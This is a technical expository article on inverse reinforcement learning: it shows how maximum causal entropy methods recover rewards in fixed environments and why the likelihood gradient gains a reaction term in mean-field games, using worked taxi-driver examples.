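# Inverse reinforcement learning when the environment reacts to the learner: recovering rewards from agents in equilibrium

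## Inferring rewards from behaviour in a fixed environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. The reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve by assigning a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem for machine learning as a way to learn a skill by watching someone who has it and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

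Economists had been studying almost the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest published real-world application they know of, researchers used Google Maps data from 110 million trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

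The standard method assumes that the environment stays the same while the researcher adjusts the candidate reward. This assumption makes the method much simpler, but it is a poor one when many agents share an environment and respond to each other.

### States, actions and visitation frequencies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. It then moves to a state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives a reward r(s, a) at every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. For a taxi driver, the state might be a stretch of road, the action a turn at the next junction, and the reward the negative of the cost of driving there.

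A policy π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state. Together with the transition probabilities and a distribution P₀ over starting states, it determines the probability of any trajectory:

p(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = P₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …

In a fixed environment, a policy determines how often the agent is expected to visit each state and take each action there. These are called visitation frequencies. Let Dₜ(s) be the probability of being in state s at time t. The total frequency D(s) is the sum of these probabilities over time, weighted by γᵗ, and D(s, a) is the same total for a state and action together. Rescaled to sum to one, these totals form an occupation measure. A policy's expected total discounted reward is the sum of D(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same D(s, a) earn the same expected total under any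 reward r(s, a).

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the inverse problem, the researcher knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and has demonstrations from an expert, meaning the agent or population whose reward the researcher wants to infer. The demonstrations do not uniquely determine the reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any demonstrations. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

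A less obvious ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1 and a potential of 10 on the city centre and 0 elsewhere, a driver gains 10 on entering the centre and loses 10 on leaving, so a round trip adds nothing. In general, the potentials of intermediate states cancel along a trajectory. Over an unlimited horizon with γ below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which no action can change. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy and that, without further knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve it is positive rescaling.

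The ambiguity is harmless for imitation in the same environment, but it matters for predicting behaviour when the transition probabilities change. Writing the shaped reward as a function of state and action alone requires averaging γΦ(s′) over the next state under the old transition probabilities. Under new ones, the extra term is generally no longer a shaping term, and the two rewards can lead to different optimal behaviour.

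### Feature matching and causal entropy

Suppose the reward is linear, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of measurable features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and the reward parameters θ are their weights. Expected total reward is then θ times the expected feature totals. Call the policy computed from a candidate θ the learner. If the learner's expected feature totals equal the expert's, both get the same expected total reward under the expert's true weights, even though those weights are unknown. Choosing the reward so that the totals agree is called feature matching.

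Many policies usually match the same totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the principle of maximum entropy to choose among them. The principle selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints, because any other would add a preference that the data do not support. The paper's version spreads probability over whole paths, which works when each action has one certain outcome.

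The path-based model makes wrong predictions when outcomes are random, because it treats good luck as something an agent can choose. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The model subtracts only log 2 from the score of the lucky path to account for its probability. With a small enough discount factor, it therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return.

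Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by measuring only the randomness in the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what the agent knew at the time. In a Markov decision process the causal entropy of a policy is

H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Maximum causal entropy IRL selects the policy with the largest causal entropy H among those that match the expert's feature totals. In work on large populations, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adopts this principle as "the least biased explanation of the data".

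To solve a constrained problem of this kind, one attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Writing θ for the multipliers turns the objective into

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ) ] − θ·(expert's feature totals).

For a given θ the last term is constant, so the rest is an ordinary reward-maximisation problem with a bonus for randomness, in which θ serves as the reward parameters. This reward is not assumed at the start but arises from the penalty for missing the feature constraints. An agent that solves this problem often makes mistakes that lose little reward but seldom makes ones that lose a lot, which fits human data better than perfect optimisation does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' standard model, in which the agent optimises perfectly but random shocks unseen by the researcher affect each option, yields the same choice probabilities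 when the shocks have the right distribution and scale.

### The backward pass and the forward pass

The policy for a given θ follows from one fact about a single choice. If the options have values x₁, …, xₖ, the probabilities that maximise expected value plus entropy are proportional to exp(xᵢ), and the maximum attained is log Σᵢ exp(xᵢ). Apply this at the last time step, where there is no future to consider, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. The result is the soft Bellman equations:

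Qₜ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a | s) = exp( Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) )

with V set to zero after the final step. Q is the expected reward plus entropy bonus from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards, and V is the same quantity before the agent has chosen. The log-sum-exp in the middle line is a smoothed maximum: it exceeds the largest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Replacing it with a plain maximum gives back the textbook algorithm for optimal control. This sweep from the end to the beginning is the backward pass. When there is no final step, one repeats the update until Q and V stop changing, and for γ below 1 they always settle on a single solution.

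The entropy bonus removes some of the ambiguity in the inverse problem. A zero reward no longer fits every expert, because it now predicts behaviour as random as possible, and doubling the reward makes the policy less random. Shaping the reward still leaves the policy unchanged. If Q and V solve the equations for one reward, then Q − Φ and V − Φ solve them for the shaped reward, and the policy depends only on Q − V.

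Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that in a fixed environment this is the whole of the remaining ambiguity. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces the policy π with v as its value function, and no other rewards produce π. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions the reward has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state.

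The forward pass uses the policy to compute the visitation frequencies. It starts from D₀(s) = P₀(s) and moves probability along one step at a time:

Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ Dₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

Multiplying the frequencies by the features and summing gives the learner's expected feature totals. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the horizon, but the two passes don't require listing them.

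### The gradient of the log-likelihood

One can reach the same method by asking which θ makes the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability splits into three parts:

log p = log P₀(s₀) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ).

The factor γᵗ in the last part is a convention that keeps the algebra consistent with discounted rewards; setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary log-likelihood. When we differentiate with respect to θ, the first two parts drop out because neither the starting distribution nor the transition probabilities depend on θ. This is the step that requires a fixed environment.

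In the third part, log πₜ equals Qₜ − Vₜ, and Qₜ is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Averaged over the expert's trajectories, the value terms cancel between one step and the next. The log-likelihood reduces to

L(θ) = θ·(expert's feature totals) − V₀ + constant,

where V₀ is averaged over starting states. The derivative of V follows from the soft Bellman equations:

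∇Vₜ(s) = Σₐ πₜ(a | s) [ φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ∇Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

Unrolled to the end of the horizon, the right-hand side is the total of the features that the learner expects to collect from s onwards. The derivation has used the fixed environment a second time here. If P changed with θ, the bracket would contain a further term, the derivative of P multiplied by the value of the next state. Without it, the gradient is

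∇L(θ) = expert's feature totals − learner's expected feature totals.

If the expert drives more motorway miles than the learner, the update raises the weight on motorways. The researcher only has to run the planning algorithm and count, not differentiate it. V₀ is convex because it is the maximum, over policies, of expressions that are linear in θ. L is therefore concave, so any local optimum is also global. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) extended the update to rewards computed by a neural network, passing the difference between the expert's and the learner's visitation frequencies back through the network as the error signal. Concavity in the network's weights is then no longer guaranteed, though Gleave and Toyer report that non-linear rewards seem to work well in practice.

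### One update with numbers

One example is a taxi shift with two periods and two states, vacant and occupied. The driver starts vacant and chooses between the station, which yields a passenger in the second period with probability 0.8, and the side streets, which yield one with probability 0.2. The driver makes no choice in the second period. The only feature equals 1 when the cab is occupied and 0 otherwise, so θ is the reward for having a passenger. We set γ = 1. In 600 recorded shifts, the driver went to the station on 500 and had a passenger on 420 of the 600, which gives an expert feature total of 420/600 = 0.70.

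The calculation starts from θ = 1. In the backward pass, the second-period values are 1 for occupied and 0 for vacant. First-period Q is then 0.8 for the station and 0.2 for the side streets, so V₀ = log(e^0.8 + e^0.2) ≈ 1.237. The learner goes to the station with probability exp(0.8 − V₀) ≈ 0.6457. In the forward pass, the frequency of the occupied state in the second period is 0.6457 × 0.8 + 0.3543 × 0.2 ≈ 0.587, which is the learner's feature total.

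The gradient is 0.70 − 0.587 = 0.113. With a step size of 5, θ rises to about 1.56, which raises the probability of choosing the station to 0.72 and the learner's feature total to 0.63. Further updates raise θ to about 2.68, where the learner chooses the station five times in six, as the driver did, and the gradient is zero.

In this example, the number of passengers exactly matches the expected count, 500 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 420, but real records are rarely so exact. If the same 600 choices had yielded 432 passengers, the expert's feature total would have been 0.72 and the fitted θ higher, even though the driver had chosen no differently. Gleave and Toyer note that the value terms cancel only if the demonstrations follow the model's transition probabilities, which a finite sample does only approximately. The discrepancy becomes small with plenty of data.

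### Where the environment stops being fixed

Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 method on GPS traces of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They modelled the road network as a decision process with more than 300,000 states and no randomness. On trips not used for fitting, the method's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. A fixed environment is a fair approximation here because a left turn leads to the same street however many other cabs make it, although congestion may slow the trip.

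Learning rewards is often useful for answering questions about people who affect one another. A ride-hailing company or a government wants to predict how everyone will behave after the rules change, and records of behaviour under the old rules are not enough to do this. Rawat and Rust cite a model of the Danish car market whose developers inferred buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed how ownership and trading would settle under lower taxes.

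The taxi case changes when the cab is empty, because the driver's chance of a pick-up on a given street then depends on how many other vacant cabs pass along it. Oda (2021) models this situation in *Equilibrium Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Ride-hailing Vehicle Network*. In the worked example, the 0.8 at the station was constant. But if every driver in the city has the same reward, raising θ sends more of them to the station, each finds fewer passengers there, and the 0.8 falls. The transition probabilities now depend on θ through the population's behaviour, so the gradient has a reaction term that feature counting leaves out.

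Traders are in a similar position because their orders move the prices others face, and so are pedestrians, who slow and divert one another. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, applied the method to pedestrians and multi-player games, but the difficulty was already visible in the 2010 paper with Bagnell and Dey. If all the other agents' policies are known, the researcher can include them in the transition probabilities, and inferring one agent's reward is again a fixed-environment problem. If the researcher has to infer everyone's policy at once, the feature constraints contain products of different agents' policies, and the problem is in general no longer convex.

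## Equilibrium when transitions depend on how everyone behaves

In a city with thousands of taxi drivers, modeling how each one responds to every other would be unmanageable, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of drivers. A mean-field game avoids this problem by assuming that the agents are so many and so similar that each responds only to the population distribution μ, the share of agents in each state. Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang and colleagues, introduced these games in the mid-2000s for continuous time. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives the discrete-time version used here.

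### The population as part of the environment

In a mean-field game, both the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, μₜ) and the reward r(s, a, μₜ) may depend on the current population distribution μₜ. In Guo and Laurière's model of crowd motion, only the reward does, because people can walk wherever they like but dislike crowded spots. In their traffic and epidemic models, the transition probabilities depend on the population. More cars on a road mean a longer wait before a driver can move on. In the epidemic model, a healthy agent who socialises becomes infected with probability w · μₜ(infected), where w is a constant, while one who keeps a distance stays healthy.

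If every agent uses the policy π, the population distribution follows the forward equation

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ).

This equation is the forward pass of the fixed-environment method, except that the transition probabilities now also depend on μₜ. Given μ₀, each policy π determines exactly one sequence of distributions, written μ^π.

Suppose every driver starts a shift at a depot and picks zone A or zone B. A share x picks A, so x describes the population distribution at the second step. The probability that a driver finds a passenger is 1 minus half the share of drivers in the same zone, which is 1 − x/2 in A and (1 + x)/2 in B. A trip pays θ = 2 in A and 1 in B, and θ is the parameter an observer would want to infer. The expected fare is 2 − x in A and (1 + x)/2 in B. If the drivers split evenly, the expected fare is 1.50 in A and 0.75 in B, but if they all go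 to A, it is 1.00 in both zones.

### Best response and population consistency

One driver among infinitely many cannot change μ. For a given μ, each agent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and a policy that maximises expected reward in it is a best response to μ. But all the agents solve the same problem at once, and their solutions determine μ. A Nash equilibrium of the mean-field game is a pair (π, μ) that satisfies two conditions:

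- Best response: π maximises expected reward when the population distribution is μ.
- Population consistency: μ = μ^π, so the population that everyone responds to is the one their responses produce.

Cui and Koeppl (2021) prove in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* that at least one equilibrium exists whenever rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with μ. In the driver example, zone A pays 1.5 − 1.5x more than zone B. This difference is positive for every x below 1, so drivers keep moving to A until all of them are there. At x = 1 the difference is zero and nobody gains by leaving, so this is the only equilibrium.

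Real populations are finite, but Cui and Koeppl also show that when all agents use the equilibrium policy, the most any one of them can gain by deviating approaches zero as the number of agents grows. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, puts this gain on the order of 1/√n for n agents. That is 0.316 for ten agents and 0.01 for ten thousand, multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. The approximation is reasonable for a city's taxis but guarantees almost nothing for a game with a few players, which needs other methods.

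### From a hard equilibrium to a soft one

Maximum-likelihood inference needs a probability for each recorded trajectory. The Nash equilibrium just defined, called a hard equilibrium, doesn't give a usable one because its agents never take an action that is even slightly worse than the best. At θ = 2 the model puts every driver in A, so a single recorded shift in B gives the whole data set a probability of zero. The same happens for every θ above 2, so the likelihood can't be used to rank these values.

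When actions tie, best response alone does not determine how often agents choose each one. In the hard equilibrium at θ = 1.5, 80 per cent of drivers go to A and both zones pay 0.90. Each driver is then indifferent, so any policy is a best response, and only population consistency determines the 80 per cent. In larger games, even population consistency may not determine the frequencies. Cui and Koeppl describe a game with infinitely many equilibria, because the agents' last action affects nothing and so can have any probability.

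Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, therefore replace the hard equilibrium with a soft one, which Cui and Koeppl had proposed independently as a computational aid. The agent now maximises

E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) + β · H(πₜ(· | sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities and β is the entropy weight. The policy that does this for a given μ is the soft best response. A soft equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) in which π is the soft best response to μ, and μ = μ^π as before.

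When μ is fixed, the usual soft Bellman equations apply, except that the reward and transition probabilities depend on μₜ. They give exactly one soft best response, which assigns positive probability to every action, so every feasible trajectory has positive probability.

For the drivers, the soft best response is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) applied to the gain from choosing A, divided by β. With β = 1, a soft equilibrium solves

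x = σ(1.5 − 1.5x).

The equation has no closed-form solution, but repeated substitution solves it numerically. Starting from x = 0.5, the right-hand side gives 0.679, then 0.618, then 0.639, and the values settle at x ≈ 0.634. At that point A gives a reward of 1.37 and B gives 0.82, and a little over a third of drivers still choose B.

### When entropy makes the equilibrium unique

Cui and Koeppl prove that a soft equilibrium exists for every positive β when rewards and transitions are continuous. Uniqueness requires further assumptions, and the usual way to prove it is to show that one round of adjustment, in which agents respond to μ and their responses produce a new μ, is a contraction. This means that each round brings any two starting distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor. There is then exactly one equilibrium, and repeating the round converges to it.

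Hard best responses almost never give a contraction. Cui and Koeppl show that if agents always choose from a finite set of policies, the result of the round either doesn't depend on μ or jumps as μ changes. Entropy smooths the jumps. Let K₁ be the most that an action's value can change per unit of change in μ, and K₂ the most that μ can change per unit of change in the policy. With n actions and a finite horizon, any entropy weight above ½ · n(n − 1) · K₁K₂ guarantees a contraction. In the driver example, n = 2 and both constants are 1, so the formula gives β > 1. A smaller weight, anything above 0.375, is also enough in this example, because the right-hand side of the driver equation has a slope of at most 1.5/(4β) in absolute value.

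When β is below 0.375, the equilibrium is still unique because A becomes less attractive as it fills up. The left-hand side of the equation rises with x and the right-hand side falls, so they can meet only once. But repeated adjustment may fail to find this equilibrium. At β = 0.1 the only solution is x ≈ 0.872, yet starting from an even split, x alternates forever between about 0.50 and almost 1.00 as drivers move to A, find it crowded and leave.

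Lasry and Lions gave a general condition of this kind, called monotonicity, which Garrido-Merchán summarizes as "crowds repel". In games where agents decide when to stop, *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) proves that a version of the condition gives a unique equilibrium at every entropy weight, including zero.

Without such a condition, more entropy is not always a remedy. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, study games without an end, in which the population distribution has settled to a constant. Let K bound how strongly the transition probabilities react to a change in state, action or population, let L do the same for the reward, and let ε be the amount of next-state probability that is the same in all circumstances. The paper's proof of uniqueness needs K < ε and

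β > K·L·(ε + K) / ( ε²(ε − K) ).

If K is larger than ε, no entropy weight satisfies the condition.

In the epidemic model, there can be more than one equilibrium however random people's choices become. Suppose w = 0.8, infected agents recover with probability 0.2 per step, and the entropy weight is so high that people socialise or keep their distance almost at random. The infected share m stays constant when new infections, 0.4 · m(1 − m), equal recoveries, 0.2 · m. Both m = 0 and m = 0.5 satisfy this, so there are two equilibria. The finite-horizon result of Cui and Koeppl avoids this problem because the starting distribution is given, and a random policy then leads to only one future. However, Akbaş and colleagues note that the entropy weight required by the available finite-horizon condition grows with the length of the horizon.

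Inverse reinforcement learning usually fixes β at 1, because multiplying the reward and the entropy weight by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged. Chen and colleagues also fix β at 1, and they assume that the demonstrations come from a unique soft equilibrium. But with β fixed, there is enough entropy for a unique equilibrium only when the rewards are small enough, and the fitting procedure changes the rewards. A search can start at a small θ with one equilibrium and move to a larger θ with several.

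### Equilibrium and social optimum

Suppose a planner could assign drivers to zones. The average fare would be

x(2 − x) + (1 − x)(1 + x)/2 = 0.5 + 2x − 1.5x²,

which is highest at x = 2/3, where it is 1.17. Left to themselves and without entropy, the drivers all choose A and average 1.00. They cannot sustain the planner's split, because A then pays 1.33 and B only 0.83, so every driver in B wants to switch.

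The planner counts each driver's effect on the other drivers, which the individual driver ignores. One more driver in A reduces the chances of everyone already there and improves the chances of those in B. At x = 1 only the first effect remains, and the other drivers together lose as much as the newcomer earns. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 for each driver, the planner would choose x ≈ 0.571, while the equilibrium is 0.634.

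The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's social cost to the planner's cost. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, 2018) extends this ratio to mean-field games and computes it for a class with explicit solutions. *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2018) identifies a structural condition under which efficient equilibria exist and quantifies the loss when the condition fails. Garrido-Merchán writes that the planner's solution and the equilibrium "coincide only in degenerate cases".

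### Treating the population as a single decision maker

The gap between equilibrium and optimum matters for inference because the first method for learning rewards in mean-field games did not account for it. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) reduced the game to one Markov decision process. Its state is the population distribution, its action is the policy that everyone uses at that step, and its reward is the population's average reward. The forward equation gives the transitions, which are deterministic. Standard inverse reinforcement learning then applies directly.

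The proof starts from individual agents. Let Vₙ(i) be the value to one agent of being in state i at step n, and average it over the population to get V*(μₙ) = Σᵢ μₙ(i) Vₙ(i). Agents in each state choose only their own action probabilities, so the sum of their separate maxima equals the maximum of the sum:

V*(μₙ) = max over policies of { average reward now + Σⱼ μₙ₊₁(j) Vₙ₊₁(j) }.

The last sum equals V*(μₙ₊₁), and substituting it gives the planner's Bellman equation.

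Individual agents treat the future values Vₙ₊₁(j) as fixed numbers, since none of them can affect the crowd. Substituting the function V*(μₙ₊₁) inside the maximum changes the problem, because the decision maker then also accounts for how its choice changes μₙ₊₁ and therefore those values. In the driver example, an individual driver takes the 2 − x on offer in A as given, while the planner knows that sending more drivers there lowers it.

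Yang and colleagues tested the method on 406 Twitter users in Atlanta. They recorded how the users' activity was distributed over 15 topics in 16 hourly steps a day for 27 days. They used 21 days for training and 6 for testing. The learned model predicted the distribution at the end of the day with 58 per cent less error than vector autoregression, a standard forecasting method, and its average error over the day was 40 per cent lower. The learned reward was highest when people moved from popular topics to other popular topics. Six test days is a small sample, and good forecasts do not show that the reward is what individual users want. Yang and colleagues wrote that the link between the learned reward and any optimisation by the population needed more empirical study.

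Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that the reduction to a single decision process is valid only for fully cooperative populations, in which every agent pursues the average reward. An optimal policy of that process maximises the population's total average reward subject to the forward equation, which is the definition of a social optimum. If self-interested agents produced the demonstrations, the method searches for a reward under which their behaviour would have been best for the whole population, and generally infers the wrong one.

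In the driver example, suppose an observer sees the soft equilibrium x = 0.634 and mistakenly assumes that it maximises the average fare plus the entropy bonus. The observer would then infer a fare in A of θ ≈ 3.23, although the true fare is 2. Without the entropy bonus, every driver chooses A in equilibrium. No finite fare would make that outcome optimal for a planner, because the planner's preferred share in A is θ/(θ + 1), which is always less than 1.

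Chen and colleagues compared the reduction with a method that infers the individual agent's reward while holding the population at its observed distribution, using five simulated games with 100 agents each. In the three non-cooperative games (product investment, malware and rock-paper-scissors), the individual method came close to the expert and the reduction deviated more. Both did well in the two cooperative games, but the individual method needed fewer demonstrations because each play provides 100 individual trajectories and only one population trajectory. Chen and colleagues scored the methods indirectly, by comparing the social optima implied by the learned and true rewards rather than the equilibria.

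The paper also describes a social optimum as one kind of equilibrium and states that a unique equilibrium is always socially optimal. The driver example contradicts both claims because its only equilibrium is x = 1, while its optimum, x = 2/3, is not an equilibrium. The case against the reduction does not depend on either claim.

### When crowds attract

Twitter users who move towards popular topics behave in the opposite way to drivers who avoid crowded zones. Cui and Koeppl give the example of a herd that hunts together and could settle on any of several hunting grounds. Taxis can work like this too, if passengers walk to wherever they expect to find cabs. Suppose the two zones are otherwise identical and the gain from choosing A is k(x − ½), where k measures how strongly the crowd attracts. With β = 1, the soft equilibrium condition is

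x = σ( k(x − ½) ).

An even split, x = ½, solves this equation for every k. The right-hand side has slope k/4 at that point, so up to k = 4 it crosses the line y = x only once. Above k = 4 it is steeper than the line there and crosses it three times. For k = 6 the equilibria are about 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93. Repeated soft best responses converge to 0.07 from any start below one half and to 0.93 from any start above it, so the even split is unstable.

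The reward alone therefore no longer predicts what the population does. An observer could have the right reward, compute the equilibrium at 0.07, and conclude that the reward is wrong because the observed value is 0.93. An entropy weight above 1.5 would restore uniqueness, but the one remaining equilibrium would be the even split, which poorly describes a population that gathers in one place.

A small change in the reward can also move the equilibrium a long way. If zone A has an extra advantage b, then x = σ(6(x − ½) + b). When the share in A starts at 0.07, it rises gradually as b increases, reaching 0.21 at b ≈ 0.415. Beyond that value the low equilibrium disappears, and the only one left is near 0.96. The equilibrium has no derivative with respect to b at the jump, so a method that adjusts rewards by following a gradient can't use one there.

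## Why the likelihood gradient becomes intractable

The difference in feature totals is the correct gradient only if the transition probabilities do not depend on θ, and in a soft equilibrium they do. A new θ changes the policy, the policy changes the population distribution, and the new distribution changes the transition probabilities and often the rewards, so the policy changes again. The correct gradient includes all of these effects, so computing it takes far more arithmetic than counting features and requires more knowledge of the environment.

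### Where θ enters the likelihood

Suppose each θ has a unique soft equilibrium (π^θ, μ^θ), and set γ = 1 to keep the formulas short. Chen and colleagues, in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, write the probability of one agent's trajectory τ as

p_θ(τ) = μ₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ πₜ^θ(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ^θ).

The soft best response has the form exp(Q − V), so the logarithm is

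log p_θ(τ) = log μ₀(s₀) + Σₜ [ Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ) ] + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ^θ).

Only the first term is free of θ. In the rest, θ appears in four places:

- Reward: θ sets the reward inside Q directly, and it also acts through μ^θ if agents dislike or enjoy crowds.
- Policy: Q includes expected future rewards, and the agent computes these with transition probabilities that depend on μ^θ.
- Transitions: the last sum contains μ^θ explicitly.
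- Normalising constant: Vₜ(s) is the logarithm of the sum that makes the action probabilities in state s add up to one, so it changes whenever the Q of any action changes.

Chen and colleagues then approximate this likelihood. They make a trajectory's probability proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward, with a single normalising constant Z summed over all feasible trajectories. This is the path-based model again, and in general it matches the exact likelihood only when transitions are deterministic. Z also depends on μ^θ, through both the rewards and the transitions.

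They call direct optimisation intractable because μ^θ has no analytical formula, and *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) gives the same reason. But the difficulty in larger games comes from the size of the calculation and the information it requires. A missing formula alone does not make a problem intractable. The driver equation x = σ(1.5 − 1.5x) has no closed-form solution either, and it is easy to solve and differentiate numerically.

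Because of the transition term, whether a driver's search succeeds carries information about θ in equilibrium, though it carries none in a fixed environment. A failed search in zone A suggests that A is crowded, which suggests that the fare there is high. At θ = 2, a failed search in A adds 0.185 to the derivative of the log-likelihood and a successful one subtracts 0.086. The two cancel when weighted by their probabilities, 0.317 and 0.683, as they should at the true θ. The driver calculations below use only the choice of zone as data.

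### How the equilibrium moves with the reward

Let Γ(μ, θ) be the result of one round of adjustment: a backward pass finds the soft best response to μ under θ, and a forward pass finds the population distribution which that policy produces. In equilibrium,

μ = Γ(μ, θ).

When θ changes, μ changes on both sides. Differentiating gives

dμ/dθ = (∂Γ/∂μ) · dμ/dθ + ∂Γ/∂θ,

and collecting the terms in dμ/dθ gives

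dμ/dθ = (I − ∂Γ/∂μ)⁻¹ · ∂Γ/∂θ.

This step applies the implicit function theorem, which requires Γ to be smooth and the inverse to exist. Soft best responses make Γ smooth when rewards and transitions are smooth in μ, whereas hard best responses jump. *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (Thöni, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to fit games to observed population movements. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (2021) uses a version in which the parameters are incentives and the formula gives the resulting shift in a Nash equilibrium.

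The factor ∂Γ/∂θ is the direct effect. It measures how the population would move if every agent responded to the new reward but expected the crowd to stay where it was. The inverse adds everyone's reaction to everyone else's movement. If adjustment is a contraction near the equilibrium, the inverse equals the series

I + ∂Γ/∂μ + (∂Γ/∂μ)² + …

whose terms are successive rounds of reaction.

For the drivers, Γ(x, θ) = σ( θ(1 − x/2) − (1 + x)/2 ), and the equilibrium at θ = 2 is x ≈ 0.634. The slope of the logistic function there is x(1 − x) ≈ 0.232, so

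∂Γ/∂θ = 0.232 × (1 − x/2) ≈ 0.159

∂Γ/∂x = −0.232 × (θ + 1)/2 ≈ −0.348

dx/dθ = 0.159 / (1 + 0.348) ≈ 0.118.

If the crowd is held fixed, the derivative of the share of drivers in A with respect to the fare is 0.159, which is 35 per cent higher than the correct value of 0.118. A higher fare attracts drivers, the crowding puts some of them off, the reduced crowding attracts a few back, and so on. The partial sums of the series, which add these reactions one at a time, are 0.159, 0.103, 0.123 and 0.116, and they converge to 0.118. If the fare rises from 2 to 2.1, the share in A rises from 0.634 to 0.646. A forecast that ignored the reaction to crowding would give 0.650.

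An inverse of the same form appears even when the population is fixed. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) use one in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* to calculate how an agent's Q values respond to the reward. Their matrix consists of transition probabilities multiplied by a discount factor below 1, so the series always converges. But the entries of ∂Γ/∂μ can be negative or large, so the series may not converge and the inverse may not exist.

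### The reaction term

The full derivative of the log-likelihood can now be written out. Take a reward that is linear in features of the state and action, and average over the expert's trajectories, which come from the population distribution μ^E. Then

dL/dθ = (expert's feature totals − learner's feature totals) + M + R.

The term M is a mismatch between two sets of transition probabilities:

M = Σₜ E[ Σₛ′ ( P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ^θ) − P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ^E) ) · ∇Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

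In a fixed environment, the value terms in the likelihood gradient cancel. Here they leave a remainder, M, because the demonstrations are generated under the expert's crowd while the model uses the learner's crowd, μ^θ. The feature difference plus M is the derivative of the likelihood with the crowd held fixed at μ^θ.

R is the reaction term:

R = Σₜ E[ ∂/∂μ ( log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) + log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) ) ] · dμ/dθ.

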